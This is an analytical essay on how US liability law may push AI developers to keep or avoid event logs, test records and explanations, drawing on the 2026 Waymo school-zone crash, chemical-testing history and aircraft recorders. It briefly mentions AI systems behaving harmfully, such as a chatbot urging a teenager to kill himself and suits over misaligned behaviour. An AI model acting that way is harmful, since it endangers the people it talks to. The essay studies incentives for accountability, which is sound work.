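# Liability law and the incentives of AI developers to make their systems legible

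## Liability rules, evidence and the three kinds of record

Liability law determines who pays when one person or company harms another. In the United States, most of it is tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Judges make most tort rules, which vary by state. To apply them to an AI system, a court has to find out what the system did, why, and what its developer knew beforehand. The developer starts out with most of that evidence. A system is legible when an outsider with access can reconstruct and check its behaviour and development. Records can clear a developer or help prove the case against it, so liability might push developers to make their systems either more or less legible.

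A minor accident in California illustrates what there is to find out after a crash. On the morning of January 23, 2026, a driverless Jaguar operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, draws on video from the school's camera and from the car. The child got out of the last vehicle in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, into the path of the Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph. The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet back. She had minor injuries.

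The NTSB account gives no speed at impact. In the blog post *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo reports that the car braked to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The post includes no data from which a reader could check either figure.

If the child's family sued, a court would want to know when the car first detected her and whether it could have braked sooner. It would also have to decide whether 17 mph was too fast beside a school at drop-off time, whatever the posted limit, and whether Waymo had ever looked into that. Five days after the crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an investigation into much the same questions. Its opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2026), raises the questions of whether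 the car "exercised appropriate caution" with a school and children so close, and how Waymo meant its system to behave in such places.

### Event logs, development records and explanations

NHTSA followed up with a long list of demands, which Waymo repeated in its reply. Some were for event logs, the automatic records of what a system sensed, computed and did. NHTSA wanted video starting 30 seconds before contact, synchronised with the car's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go. Others were for development records, the documents that show what a developer tested, found, discussed and decided before and after release. NHTSA asked for every test, simulation or study related to the behaviour, including drafts, and every relevant design change from the past three years.

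It also asked for a "brief explanation" of the decision-making behind each collision, with extra views of the system's perception and planning where the video alone did not make the behaviour interpretable. An explanation here is an account of why a model produced a given output. It can come from a model simple enough to read directly, or from interpretability methods applied to a complex one.

A developer can disclose one kind of record and withhold another. Video can show when a car braked but not whether its engineers had ever debated a lower speed near schools. A complete set of test reports may contain nothing about a particular incident.

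An explanation of a complex model usually doesn't exist until somebody makes one. Making one after an accident requires the original inputs and the exact version of the software, which is presumably why NHTSA asked for version details fine enough to capture each update. Even then, the explanation may be of little use. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, reports that explanation methods can disagree with one another, that data scientists cannot reliably choose between them, and that an explanation of only a small piece of a complex system can mislead the people who use it. A judge who receives an explanation from a defendant therefore has reason to ask which other methods the defendant tried.

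It also matters to whom a system is legible. Its developer may understand it well while nobody else does. O'Shaughnessy, drawing on work by Metcalf and colleagues, notes that the developer then produces the information, judges it and decides what to do about it, with no outside forum to force a change. An investigator with legal powers can see much more than other outsiders. A court sees what the two sides present, which depends on the rules of evidence and on how hard the lawyers push. The public mostly sees what a company or an agency chooses to publish. In Santa Monica, for example, the speed at impact came from the company's blog.

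### What the injured person must prove

To establish negligence, a claimant must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care (breach) and that this failure caused the injury (causation). *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that the duty to take reasonable care already applies to the companies building the most capable AI models. Courts treat violating a safety statute or failing to meet industry standards as strong evidence of breach. The injury must also have been foreseeable, a concept the paper calls "somewhat nebulous and pliable". An event log showing that a car failed to brake does not by itself prove that anyone was careless. Breach concerns the conduct of people and companies, so much of the evidence for it is in development records.

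Under strict liability, the defendant pays for harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. The claimant doesn't have to prove breach but still has to prove causation. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they weigh how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how useful and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but note that courts are reluctant to extend the rule to new activities.

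Product liability applies to makers and sellers of defective products, and here the claimant must prove a defect and causation. People often describe it as strict, but it is a mixture. The usual starting points are two Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute that many courts follow, and CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a legal casebook, reprints both. Under the 1965 version a seller is liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even after it "has exercised all possible care". The 1998 version sorts defects into three kinds:

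- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design.
- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe.
- A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced those risks, and leaving them out has the same result.

Liability for manufacturing defects is strict. Design and warning claims depend on what was reasonable, which makes them similar to negligence claims. For AI, design claims will probably matter most. Copies of a program are normally identical, so a manufacturing defect would have to be something like a miscalibrated sensor or a corrupted installation.

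Courts have two main tests for a defective design. The California Supreme Court adopted both in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a claimant in California can succeed under either. Under the consumer expectation test, a design is defective if the product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. The state's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), extends this to misuse the maker could reasonably have foreseen. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its benefits do not outweigh its dangers. A jury may be able to apply the consumer expectation test with little more than an event log and common sense, but to weigh risk against utility it needs the design history, which covers the options the developer had, what each would have cost and how each performed in testing.

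States differ on who must supply that history. In California, once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Under the 1998 Restatement, the claimant apparently has to show a reasonable alternative design, a requirement the casebook describes as controversial. For a neural network, that could mean showing that a differently trained or more tightly restricted model would have avoided the harm. An outsider probably could not show this without access to the model and its test results.

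All of this assumes that the AI system is a product. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in May 2024, there was little case law on whether software counts as one, and the most common answer was that it doesn't unless it comes inside a physical product. A car is clearly a physical product, but product liability rules cover those who sell or distribute products. Waymo runs its own cars and sells rides, so negligence may well be the simpler claim against it.

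### Burden of proof and discovery

In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has the burden of proof and must show that the claim is more likely than not to be true, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. When the evidence on breach, defect or causation is missing or does not settle the point, the claimant normally loses.

Strict liability does not remove this problem. In *Ford v. Ledesma*, a 2007 Texas case that CALI reprints, a nearly new pickup truck lurched, hit two parked cars and was left with its rear axle out of place. The driver claimed that a manufacturing defect had moved the axle and caused the crash, while Ford claimed that the crash had moved it. A jury believed the driver and awarded $215,380, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the instructions had let the jury find a defect without finding that the truck departed from its specifications. Under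 Texas law, showing that a product failed is generally not enough. The claimant has to identify a specific defect and rule out other causes. The driver and an eyewitness contradicted each other about which of two events, a moment apart, came first, and a good event log might have settled the dispute.

Some claimants may never learn that AI was involved in the harm they suffered. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone whose bank login a criminal has stolen with the help of an AI model. One remedy is a presumption, a rule that treats a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. European lawmakers have gone further with presumptions than American lawmakers have.

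In the United States, claimants obtain evidence mainly through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material on request. Lawyers can demand documents and data, send written questions that the other side must answer, and question witnesses under oath before trial. A judge can limit requests that are out of proportion to the case, and privilege protects certain communications, such as those with a lawyer, from disclosure. Even so, a claimant with a plausible case can obtain internal test results and emails that companies would not publish.

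Discovery can make an AI system more legible, but it has two limits. It covers only documents that exist, so a developer that never ran a test has no test report to hand over. The information it produces may also stay with the two legal teams, because judges often issue protective orders that keep commercially sensitive material confidential, and the great majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment.

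### Lost evidence

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. In American federal courts, that duty begins when litigation is pending or reasonably foreseeable, as it is for a company whose car has just hit a child. A company that knows of no accident generally breaks no duty to future claimants by routinely overwriting its logs every few days. The duty to preserve evidence also does not require anyone to make a recording.

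Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in its current form since December 2015, governs what a federal court may do about lost electronic evidence. The fullest account is *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the law journal *Judicature*. The court must first find that the party should have preserved the information, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that nobody can restore or replace the information. Reasonable steps need not be perfect, though judges may expect more from a company with long experience of litigation. If a copy turns up elsewhere, Rule 37(e) does not apply, even to a party that deleted the file on purpose. The judge would have to use other powers to punish the attempt.

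Once those conditions hold, the court can respond at two levels. If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". For example, the judge may tell the jury to treat certain facts as established, bar the party that lost the data from raising a defence, or let both sides argue about the missing data.

The harshest measures require a finding that the party acted with "intent to deprive" its opponent of the information. The court may then presume that the evidence was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must draw that conclusion (an adverse inference), or decide the whole case against the party that lost the data. Before 2015, several federal appeals courts, including the Second Circuit, had allowed an adverse inference for negligence alone. The Second Circuit confirmed the change in February 2025 in *Hoffer v.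 Tellone*, a case about a missing video of a man being tased, when it held that the man had to prove intent by a preponderance of the evidence. Even gross negligence is not enough, according to Cahill's *Second Circuit Says Specific Intent Is Required to Impose Sanctions for Spoliation* (2025), a law firm's note that describes an emerging consensus among the appeals courts.

This means that the party holding the data risks fairly little by losing it carelessly. Proving intent requires evidence of who decided to delete what, and when, and the same party tends to hold that evidence.

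Physical evidence comes under older and sometimes harsher law. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), which *Rule 37(e)* discusses, a man sued over a crash in a borrowed car. He had neither preserved the car nor told General Motors in time for the company to examine it, perhaps only through negligence. The appeals court held that this failure justified dismissing his case. After a crash today, the wrecked car and the data stored inside it can fall under different rules. State courts, which hear many injury suits, have their own spoliation rules.

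A statute may separately require a company to keep certain data. Breaking such a statute is not automatically spoliation, but a judge may infer that the company lost the data deliberately if it knew of the requirement and normally followed it. A judge may also find that the company should have anticipated the lawsuit if the requirement exists to protect people like the claimant.

### Punitive damages

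Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish reckless or malicious conduct, and for a large company they can be the most alarming part of a lawsuit. The tests vary by state. In California, the claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual preponderance of the evidence. Malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. When the defendant is a corporation, the claimant must also tie that state of mind to an officer, director or managing agent.

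So these awards depend heavily on who knew what, and an event log seldom shows that. The evidence is in test results, emails from worried engineers and notes of the meeting at which a manager decided to release the system anyway. Suppose a developer's own simulations had shown its cars approaching schools too fast. If the company did nothing, the report on those simulations could turn an ordinary negligence claim into a case for punitive damages. But if it slowed the cars down, the same report would be some of its best evidence of reasonable care.

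## What theory predicts about keeping or avoiding records

A developer has to decide whether to run such simulations before it knows what they will show. If it expects good results, or is ready to act on bad ones, the report will probably help it in court. If it suspects a problem and does not want to pay for a fix, it may be better off not running them. Event logs involve a similar choice, because whoever designs a system also decides what it records and how long to keep the data.

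Records help a careful developer show that it took care, and they help a developer dispute an exaggerated claim that relies on the claimant's memory. Any developer can also use records to prevent the next accident. This benefit is large for software because a fix can go to every copy at once.

Missing records can also look bad. If jurors know that a company could have logged an event, they may guess that the log would have been damaging. A company whose log is only mildly embarrassing then does better to produce it, which makes companies that still produce nothing look worse. Economists call this unravelling. It works only if outsiders know what the company could have recorded. The intent requirement in Rule 37(e) also weakens this effect in federal court.

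Lawsuits also give developers reasons to avoid keeping records. Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a company building general-purpose AI models can point to its testing as proof of reasonable care. But the same results may help a claimant prove causation, and they may show that the company knew of the risk, which can bring punitive damages. Fear of bad publicity already discourages testing, and Ramakrishnan thinks the prospect of being sued discourages it further.

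### Untested chemicals

The classic account of companies avoiding evidence is Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). At the time, more than 80% of the chemicals on the market had no toxicity research at all. Wagner blames this partly on the rule for proving causation. Someone who develops cancer decades after using a product must produce scientific research showing that the product can cause that kind of illness. The manufacturer is in the best position to do this research, since it knows what is in the product and may keep the composition secret. If it does none, probably nobody else will, since the research is slow (a government study of a single chemical took six to eight years). The claim then fails for lack of evidence, a result Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

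A manufacturer that tests its products takes a legal risk. Some states offer a defence to companies whose research was state of the art, but claimants can usually choose where to sue, and companies cannot be sure in advance what the standard requires. If a company's testing falls slightly short, it has no defence and its adverse results are on record.

Wagner's complaint is about companies that leave questions unanswered when ordinary tests could settle them. Some questions are beyond such tests. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, at the doses people receive, a laboratory would need three million exposed animals and three million more for comparison. Similarly, an AI developer can't test every conversation its chatbot will have, but it can measure how often the chatbot encourages self-harm in a few thousand simulated ones.

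Wagner examined 43 chemicals and found that patents mentioning a chemical typically outnumbered toxicity studies on it by a factor of ten to a thousand. The number of patents had almost no correlation with the number of long-term animal studies (0.09) and a moderate one with the number of toxicity studies of all kinds (0.48). Of 195 studies of effects on humans, 95% had authors at universities or research institutions, although companies may have paid for some of them. These figures show that companies invested far more in using the chemicals than in publishing research on their dangers, but not how much of the gap liability law caused. Wagner acknowledges that testing was also expensive, and that customers rarely rewarded it and regulators rarely demanded it. The 43 chemicals also came from a group that Wagner chose because information on them seemed scarce. Companies may have run tests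 without disclosing the results, though Wagner doubts that many did, given what courts had done to firms caught with damaging research in their files.

Margaret Berger, another American law professor, reached a similar view the same year in *Eliminating General Causation*. She argued that a company may rationally conclude that "it is not in the corporation's best interest to test ...", a phrase Ramakrishnan quotes. She proposed no longer requiring proof that the product can cause the illness, and instead making companies liable for failing to do the research and share it. Wagner returned to the subject in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2024), which describes companies that go further and manipulate the published science on their own products.

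How much of this applies to AI depends on the type of harm. Wagner limits the argument to injuries that appear long after exposure and have many possible causes. When the injury is immediate, causation is much easier to prove, so ignorance protects a company less. In the Santa Monica case, for example, nobody doubts which car hit the child. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is more like the chemical cases, as is a cyberattack in which the attacker may have used any of several models.

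### A model of the choice to keep a log

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when keeping a log saves a developer money. Suppose each accident causes harm *H* of $10 million and the developer is at fault in a share *f* of accidents. With a log, the developer loses in court with probability *a* = 0.9 when it was at fault and *b* = 0.05 when it was not. Without a log, the court cannot tell these cases apart, and the developer loses with probability *m*. The expected payment per accident is *H*[*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*] with the log and *Hm* without it.

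| Share of accidents that are the developer's fault | With a log | No log, *m* = 0.2 | No log, *m* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0.4 | $3.9m | $2m | $7m |
| *f* = 0.1 | $1.35m | $2m | $7m |

A developer at fault in 40% of its accidents should keep a log if missing evidence usually counts against it, and avoid one if missing evidence usually counts against the claimant. A developer at fault in only 10% should keep a log in both cases. More generally, keeping a log reduces a developer's payments when *f* is below (*m* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*), which is about 18% when *m* is 0.2 and 76% when *m* is 0.7. Under the ordinary burden of proof, *m* may be quite low, in which case the developers whose accidents most need investigating have the most reason to avoid logs.

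The log also costs money to build, store and search, and it helps to prevent accidents. Take the developer with *f* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.2. Even if the log were free, it would have to prevent nearly half of all accidents before it reduced the total damages the developer pays. But if each accident also costs the developer $10 million in repairs, lost customers and idle vehicles, a log that prevents about 14% of them is worth keeping. So a company whose business would suffer badly from another crash may keep logs even if its lawyers would prefer that it didn't.

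Deletion is a different decision, because by then the developer can read the log. If the log shows fault, the developer's expected payment is $9 million if it keeps the log and $2 million if it deletes the log and nobody finds out. If a court that discovers a deliberate deletion decides the case against the developer, at a cost of $10 million, deletion still costs less on average unless the chance of discovery is above seven in eight. If that chance is only one in four, deletion costs more than keeping the log only when the court adds a penalty of more than $20 million. Companies have other reasons not to delete logs, including criminal law and employees who would refuse to do it or would report it. A short retention period set before any accident, or a system that never records the data, carries much less risk for the company and deprives the court of the same information.

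The model fits event logs better than development records. A log usually bears on one accident, while a report showing that a company released a system with a known flaw may help every claimant the flaw injured. Such a report can also lead to punitive damages on top of *H*. But a developer that never tests is unlikely to find the flaw, and may then pay for many more accidents.

### Strict liability and disputed causation

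Now suppose the developer is strictly liable and everyone agrees its system caused the harm. It pays $10 million with or without the log (*a*, *b* and *m* are all 1), so fear of compensation claims gives it no reason to avoid the log. Its only reason to keep the log is to prevent accidents. That can be reason enough, because the developer now pays for every accident, including those that were not its fault. A log that prevents one accident in twenty saves $500,000 for each accident that would otherwise have happened.

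This result no longer holds once causation is in dispute. Let *f* now be the share of claims in which the system caused the harm, set at 60%. Using the same figures, the developer expects to pay $5.6 million per claim with a log that reveals causation, and $2 million without one if *m* is 0.2. Under strict liability, proof of causation is enough to make even a careful developer pay. The gap is smaller under negligence. If the developer was careless in only half of the cases in which its system caused harm, it should lose 30% of claims, and the expected payment with the log falls to $3.05 million.

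According to Wagner, Steven Shavell argued in 1992 that strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information about risks, because they bear all the losses. Shavell also found that a company may refuse even nearly free information under a negligence rule that judges it only by what it actually knew. Wagner replies that the strict liability result assumes claimants can prove causation with evidence from another source, which did not exist for untested chemicals.

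Ramakrishnan applies the same reasoning to how developers release AI models. A developer can publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anybody can download and run it. Or it can keep the weights private and let users send requests through an interface, where it can log them. If a criminal uses a published model in a cyberattack, the victims will often struggle to show which model it was. They have a better chance if the criminal used a logged interface. The causation requirement therefore favours publishing the weights, although Ramakrishnan considers this riskier for misuse, since the developer can no longer watch for abuse or cut anybody off.

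The liability rule can change which kind of release is cheaper for the developer, as another set of invented figures shows. Suppose that an attack would cause $1 billion of damage. If the model is released through the interface, the probability of an attack is 1% and victims can prove the link 90% of the time. With open weights, the probability is 2% and they can prove the link 20% of the time. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $9 million for the interface and $4 million for open weights, so the more dangerous release is cheaper. Under negligence, if a court regards the interface as reasonable care and open release as careless, the developer expects to pay nothing for the interface and still $4 million for open weights. That result depends on the court being willing to call open release careless, and Ramakrishnan accepts that open release is sometimes justified.

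Openly releasing a model's weights lets outside researchers study its inner workings, which they generally can't do through an interface. This makes explanations easier to produce and check, but the developer has no event log of what people did with the model.

Developers can influence the chances of winning and losing that are fixed in the model. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic defensive design" for developers who design both the medical advice and the record that will decide their liability. For instance, a diagnostic system could carefully log when a doctor accepted its recommendation but keep no record of the diagnoses it had ranked lower.

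### What negligence suits bring out

In the 1990s, several countries considered reforming medical malpractice law, and physicians' organisations lobbied for strict liability even though it would have made it easier for patients to win. Jacob and Shapira (2022), in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, attribute this to concern for reputation. Insurers usually pay the damages, but insurance doesn't cover harm to a doctor's reputation. Patients choosing a surgeon can learn more from a negligence suit, because it covers what the defendant knew and when, whether the defendant could have prevented the harm, and how the defendant's conduct compares with that of others in the field. In a strict liability suit, the parties argue mainly about what harm occurred and whether the defendant caused it.

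The liability rule matters well before judgment because it also shapes discovery. A claimant who must prove carelessness has a reason to ask for internal documents, and the defendant cannot easily object that they are irrelevant. The information can reach the public even when the parties settle. The *Chicago Tribune*'s reporting on dangerous cribs and car seats, which won a Pulitzer Prize in 2008, drew on sworn testimony and documents from lawsuits that had all settled.

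Jacob and Shapira conclude that courts should apply something close to negligence to autonomous vehicles while the technology is young. The common view is that new and risky technologies call for strict liability. Reputation is one of several considerations they present. They also concede that the distinction between negligence and strict liability is often blurred. Claimants under strict liability still look for evidence of recklessness when they seek punitive damages, many claimants plead both theories, and design-defect claims already involve questions of fault. If a strict liability suit against an AI developer included a claim for punitive damages, it could bring out many of the same emails as a negligence suit.

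In the formal model in *Informational Properties of Liability Regimes*, outsiders learn more from findings of fault than from findings of strict liability only if the evidence about the defendant's conduct is informative enough. Otherwise the inquiry into fault adds noise. If a developer kept few notes on why it released an AI model, outsiders may not learn much about its next model from a jury's view of how careful it was.

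The main example in Jacob and Shapira also supports their case less than they suggest. After a driver died in a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016, early press coverage blamed the car. Coverage turned in the company's favour seven months later, when the federal car safety regulator reported that it had found no defect in the collision avoidance system. An inquiry into fault did change opinion, but it was a regulator's investigation rather than a negligence suit. Jacob and Shapira answer that regulators will not have the resources to investigate every crash.

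A larger gap is that the theory mostly covers which liability rule leads to more disclosure of existing documents, whereas Wagner's manufacturers respond to the rule by not creating the documents. A negligence rule may bring out more of what exists and also give companies more reason to write less down, and we cannot tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

### Weil and Ramakrishnan on strict liability for AI

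Two American law professors, Gabriel Weil and Ramakrishnan, have recently disagreed sharply over liability for advanced AI. Weil wants strict liability for the most dangerous systems. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, combined with regulation that has government or neutral experts check that developers investigate their systems' risks before anyone gets hurt. Others favour a mixture. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) proposes different rules for different uses and harms. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes replacing lawsuits over some AI injuries with a federal compensation scheme modelled on workers' compensation. That would remove much of developers' reason to hide evidence of fault, but also the pretrial discovery that now uncovers it.

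Weil's first premise is that courts in negligence cases examine too few of the defendant's decisions. In an essay for the magazine Noema, Weil points out that after a car accident the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but never whether the trip was worth the risk or the car needed to be so large. By the same logic, a court would examine an AI developer's precautions but not its decision to build and release a poorly understood system. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", so a court would have no missing precaution to identify.

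Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a system despite a large risk that nobody can control may itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that had defended a suit over dangerously misaligned behaviour by saying that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan's argument seems legally sound, although courts have yet to apply it to a frontier model. It also makes the records of the release decision central to the case. Because the Pennsylvania rule depends on what the company knew or should have known, developers still have an incentive to know less, at least where a court is unlikely to find that they should have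 looked.

Another concern is opacity. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin argued that fault-based suits over highly automated vehicles would turn into costly contests about obscure engineering failures. Ramakrishnan thinks courts can mostly avoid such contests by judging a developer on its policies, its release decisions and its system's accident rate, just as they judge whether an employer supervised its staff properly without a theory of how the brain works. This argument is fairly convincing on the question of breach. If it is right, claimants need development records far more than they need explanations of how a model works, and liability gives developers little reason to make their models interpretable.

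Opacity is a bigger problem for proving causation. If the developer skipped a safety test, Weil observes, the claimant has to show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would have acted on it. Strict liability removes that step. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement. When a company fails to give a warning, some courts presume that the customer would have heeded one. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that a jury may infer causation when an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident and that kind of accident happens.

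These doctrines would help someone who can prove that the developer skipped the test and that its model was involved, but they do much less for someone who cannot show that any particular model played a part. In the asbestos cases, which Ramakrishnan also cites, courts loosened the rules a great deal, but scientists had already established that asbestos causes the disease, and the difficulty was tying an injury to a particular manufacturer. Nobody had done that research for most of the chemicals Wagner discusses. Strict liability would not help there either, because it also requires proof of causation.

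Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, such as a chatbot urging a teenager to kill himself. In the logging model, this raises *m*. A developer that had tested properly would then need its test records to rebut the inference, so it would have more reason to keep them.

Punitive damages further complicate the case for strict liability. Even if a developer must compensate victims however careful it was, evidence of carelessness can still bring punitive damages and, in practice, larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish both, though Ramakrishnan thinks this would weaken the incentive to take care. Weil would instead have courts award punitive damages, even without malice, after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that developers pay in advance for disasters they could never afford afterwards. The award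 would then depend less on whether the developer knew of the risk. But the court would need to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been, and the best evidence would probably be the developer's own tests, so developers could again have a motive to avoid testing.

Weil's proposal is partly a response to insolvency, which Ramakrishnan counts against strict liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose between three safety programmes:

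- a basic one costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk;
- an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% risk;
- a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1% risk.

Under strict liability, the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion. Moving from the basic to the advanced programme costs $40 million and saves only $25 million in expected losses, so a purely self-interested developer keeps the basic one. Under negligence, if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, adopting it eliminates the developer's liability altogether and saves $50 million.

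Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives developers a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger programmes. But on these figures, the comprehensive programme costs $190 million more than the basic one and can save the developer at most $50 million. Neither negligence nor strict liability would be enough to make the developer choose it, even though moving from the advanced to the comprehensive programme would save society $800 million in expected damage for an extra $150 million. Negligence still does better than strict liability here, and it rewards documentation because the developer escapes bankruptcy only if it can prove which programme it ran.

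### Predictions

These arguments lead to predictions that actual cases can test.

- Companies will log events in detail and volunteer the data when they expect the logs to clear them, or expect to take the blame if data is missing. Where claimants lose without data and the logs would often show fault, companies will record less, keep it for a shorter time or resist handing it over.
- The same company will be quick to publish after an accident in which its log helps, and slow after one in which it hurts. Companies that released damaging logs just as promptly, with no regulator or court forcing them, would be evidence against the whole theory of avoidance.
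- Companies will guard development records more closely than event logs. Some will avoid writing down bad news, and others will have lawyers run the investigation so that privilege covers the results.
- Avoidance will be strongest where causation is hard to prove, as with gradual psychological harm or an unfair loan decision, and weakest after collisions.
- Liability alone will do little to make developers choose simpler models or invest in explanations. That should change where the law requires them to give reasons, or makes them lose if they cannot.
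- Compulsory recording, and rules that make the developer lose when evidence is missing, will change behaviour more than a switch between negligence and strict liability.

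## Aircraft recorders: compulsory recording with limits on its use in court

Airliners carry two recorders, and both produce event logs. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and the position of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation and other sounds, such as alarms and engine noise. American rules have required flight data recorders since the late 1950s and voice recorders since the mid-1960s. An international convention that predates both rules spares injured passengers from having to prove that the airline was careless. Aviation is therefore a rough test of whether liability would have led airlines to keep these records without a mandate.

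### How recorders became compulsory

The first American attempts to require flight recorders failed because nobody could supply a suitable device. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the country's air safety rules, required a recorder after a series of crashes in the early 1940s. According to *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006), wartime shortages delayed development, and the Board postponed its deadline three times before repealing the rule in 1944. The Board issued a second rule, *Flight Recorders for Scheduled Air Carrier Operations* (1947), because it believed recorders had since become available. It withdrew that rule a year later because it still could not find a suitable one.

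The third rule, the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Flight Recorders* (1957), lasted. It gave airlines until July 1958 to fit recorders to large aircraft approved to fly above 25,000 feet, mainly the coming jets. Each recorder had to log time, airspeed, altitude, heading and vertical acceleration. Supporters thought recorders might have been of some use in about a quarter of the accidents the Board's analysts had studied. Opponents thought the share was much smaller, doubted that the one available model was reliable, and estimated that recorders would cost the scheduled airlines $9 million over five years. The Board agreed that the cost was too high for lower-flying aircraft and exempted them. Its summary of the debate does not mention lawsuits.

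David Warren, a fuel chemist at the Australian government's Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne, had the idea for the voice recorder in 1953. During a meeting about unexplained crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner, he realised that a pocket dictation machine in the cockpit might have preserved a clue. In a memo of April 1954, he proposed a recorder that would keep the last two minutes of conversation on a loop of steel wire.

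*The ARL 'Black Box' Flight Recorder* (Sear, 2001), a history thesis based on interviews and the laboratory's papers, describes the years of indifference that followed. Warren's laboratory sent the memo to airlines, regulators and the Comet manufacturer's agents, but got no reply. A manager at the airline Ansett later called the recorder "a solution looking for a problem", because Australian airlines had few accidents and worried more about metal fatigue. The air force's scientific adviser predicted that it would produce "more expletives than explanations" and wrote that the service regarded the loss of aircraft as "an accepted risk with a predictable cost".

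Commercial firms saw little profit in it either. The electronics company EMI took over the project at the end of 1958 and gave it back within six months, after its financial staff judged that development would cost at least as much as the expected profit. Manufacturers wanted a legal requirement before they would invest, but the civil aviation department would not impose one until the device was proven.

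In June 1960 an airliner crashed into the sea off Mackay in Queensland, killing all 29 people on board, and a public inquiry could not find the cause. The Australian government then promised to require recorders, and in January 1963 it made voice recorders compulsory, apparently before any other country. The United States followed with the Federal Aviation Agency's *Installation of Cockpit Voice Recorders in Large Airplanes* (1964), which gave airlines until July 1966 to equip their jets and other turbine-powered aircraft.

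### Whether liability played a part

Neither Grossi nor Sear describes an airline that fitted crash recorders across its fleet before a government required them. Grossi writes that the 1957 rule created a market, which then attracted more manufacturers. American airlines' stated objections to the rules were cost, reliability and the revenue they would lose while mechanics installed the equipment. In 1964 their trade association also argued that voice recordings could mislead investigators. For example, a pilot might say that the approach lights were not visible, then see them a moment later and say nothing. The Federal Aviation Agency does not report that the association linked this concern about evidence to lawsuits. Airlines may have feared lawsuits without telling a regulator, so their internal files would be better evidence.

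Liability should have given airlines some reason to want recorders. Under the Warsaw Convention of 1929, an airline was liable for a passenger's death or injury in an accident on an international flight unless it proved that it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the damage. Missing evidence therefore counted against the airline, which is when a careful company should want a log. But the convention also capped damages at about $8,300 per passenger. At that price, recorders would have had to clear airlines of liability for more than a thousand deaths in five years to recoup the $9 million that opponents of the 1957 rule estimated. (Most American passengers were on domestic flights, where ordinary negligence law applied and awards could be much larger.)

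The cap did not apply if the claimant proved wilful misconduct, and a recording of the pilots might provide that proof. Because an airline otherwise owed so little, a voice recorder could easily hurt its case more than help it.

Later agreements moved closer to strict liability. In 1966, under American pressure, airlines flying to and from the United States accepted liability of up to $75,000 per passenger regardless of fault. The Montreal Convention of 1999 has replaced the Warsaw system on most routes. It rules out punitive damages and makes the airline pay proven damages regardless of its own fault up to a threshold, currently a little over $200,000 per passenger. Above the threshold, the airline still pays unless it proves that it was not negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame. A log can therefore help a careful airline defend against claims above the threshold, and it can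 help the airline recover money from a manufacturer. But recorders were already compulsory by then, so we can test only whether airlines recorded more than they had to.

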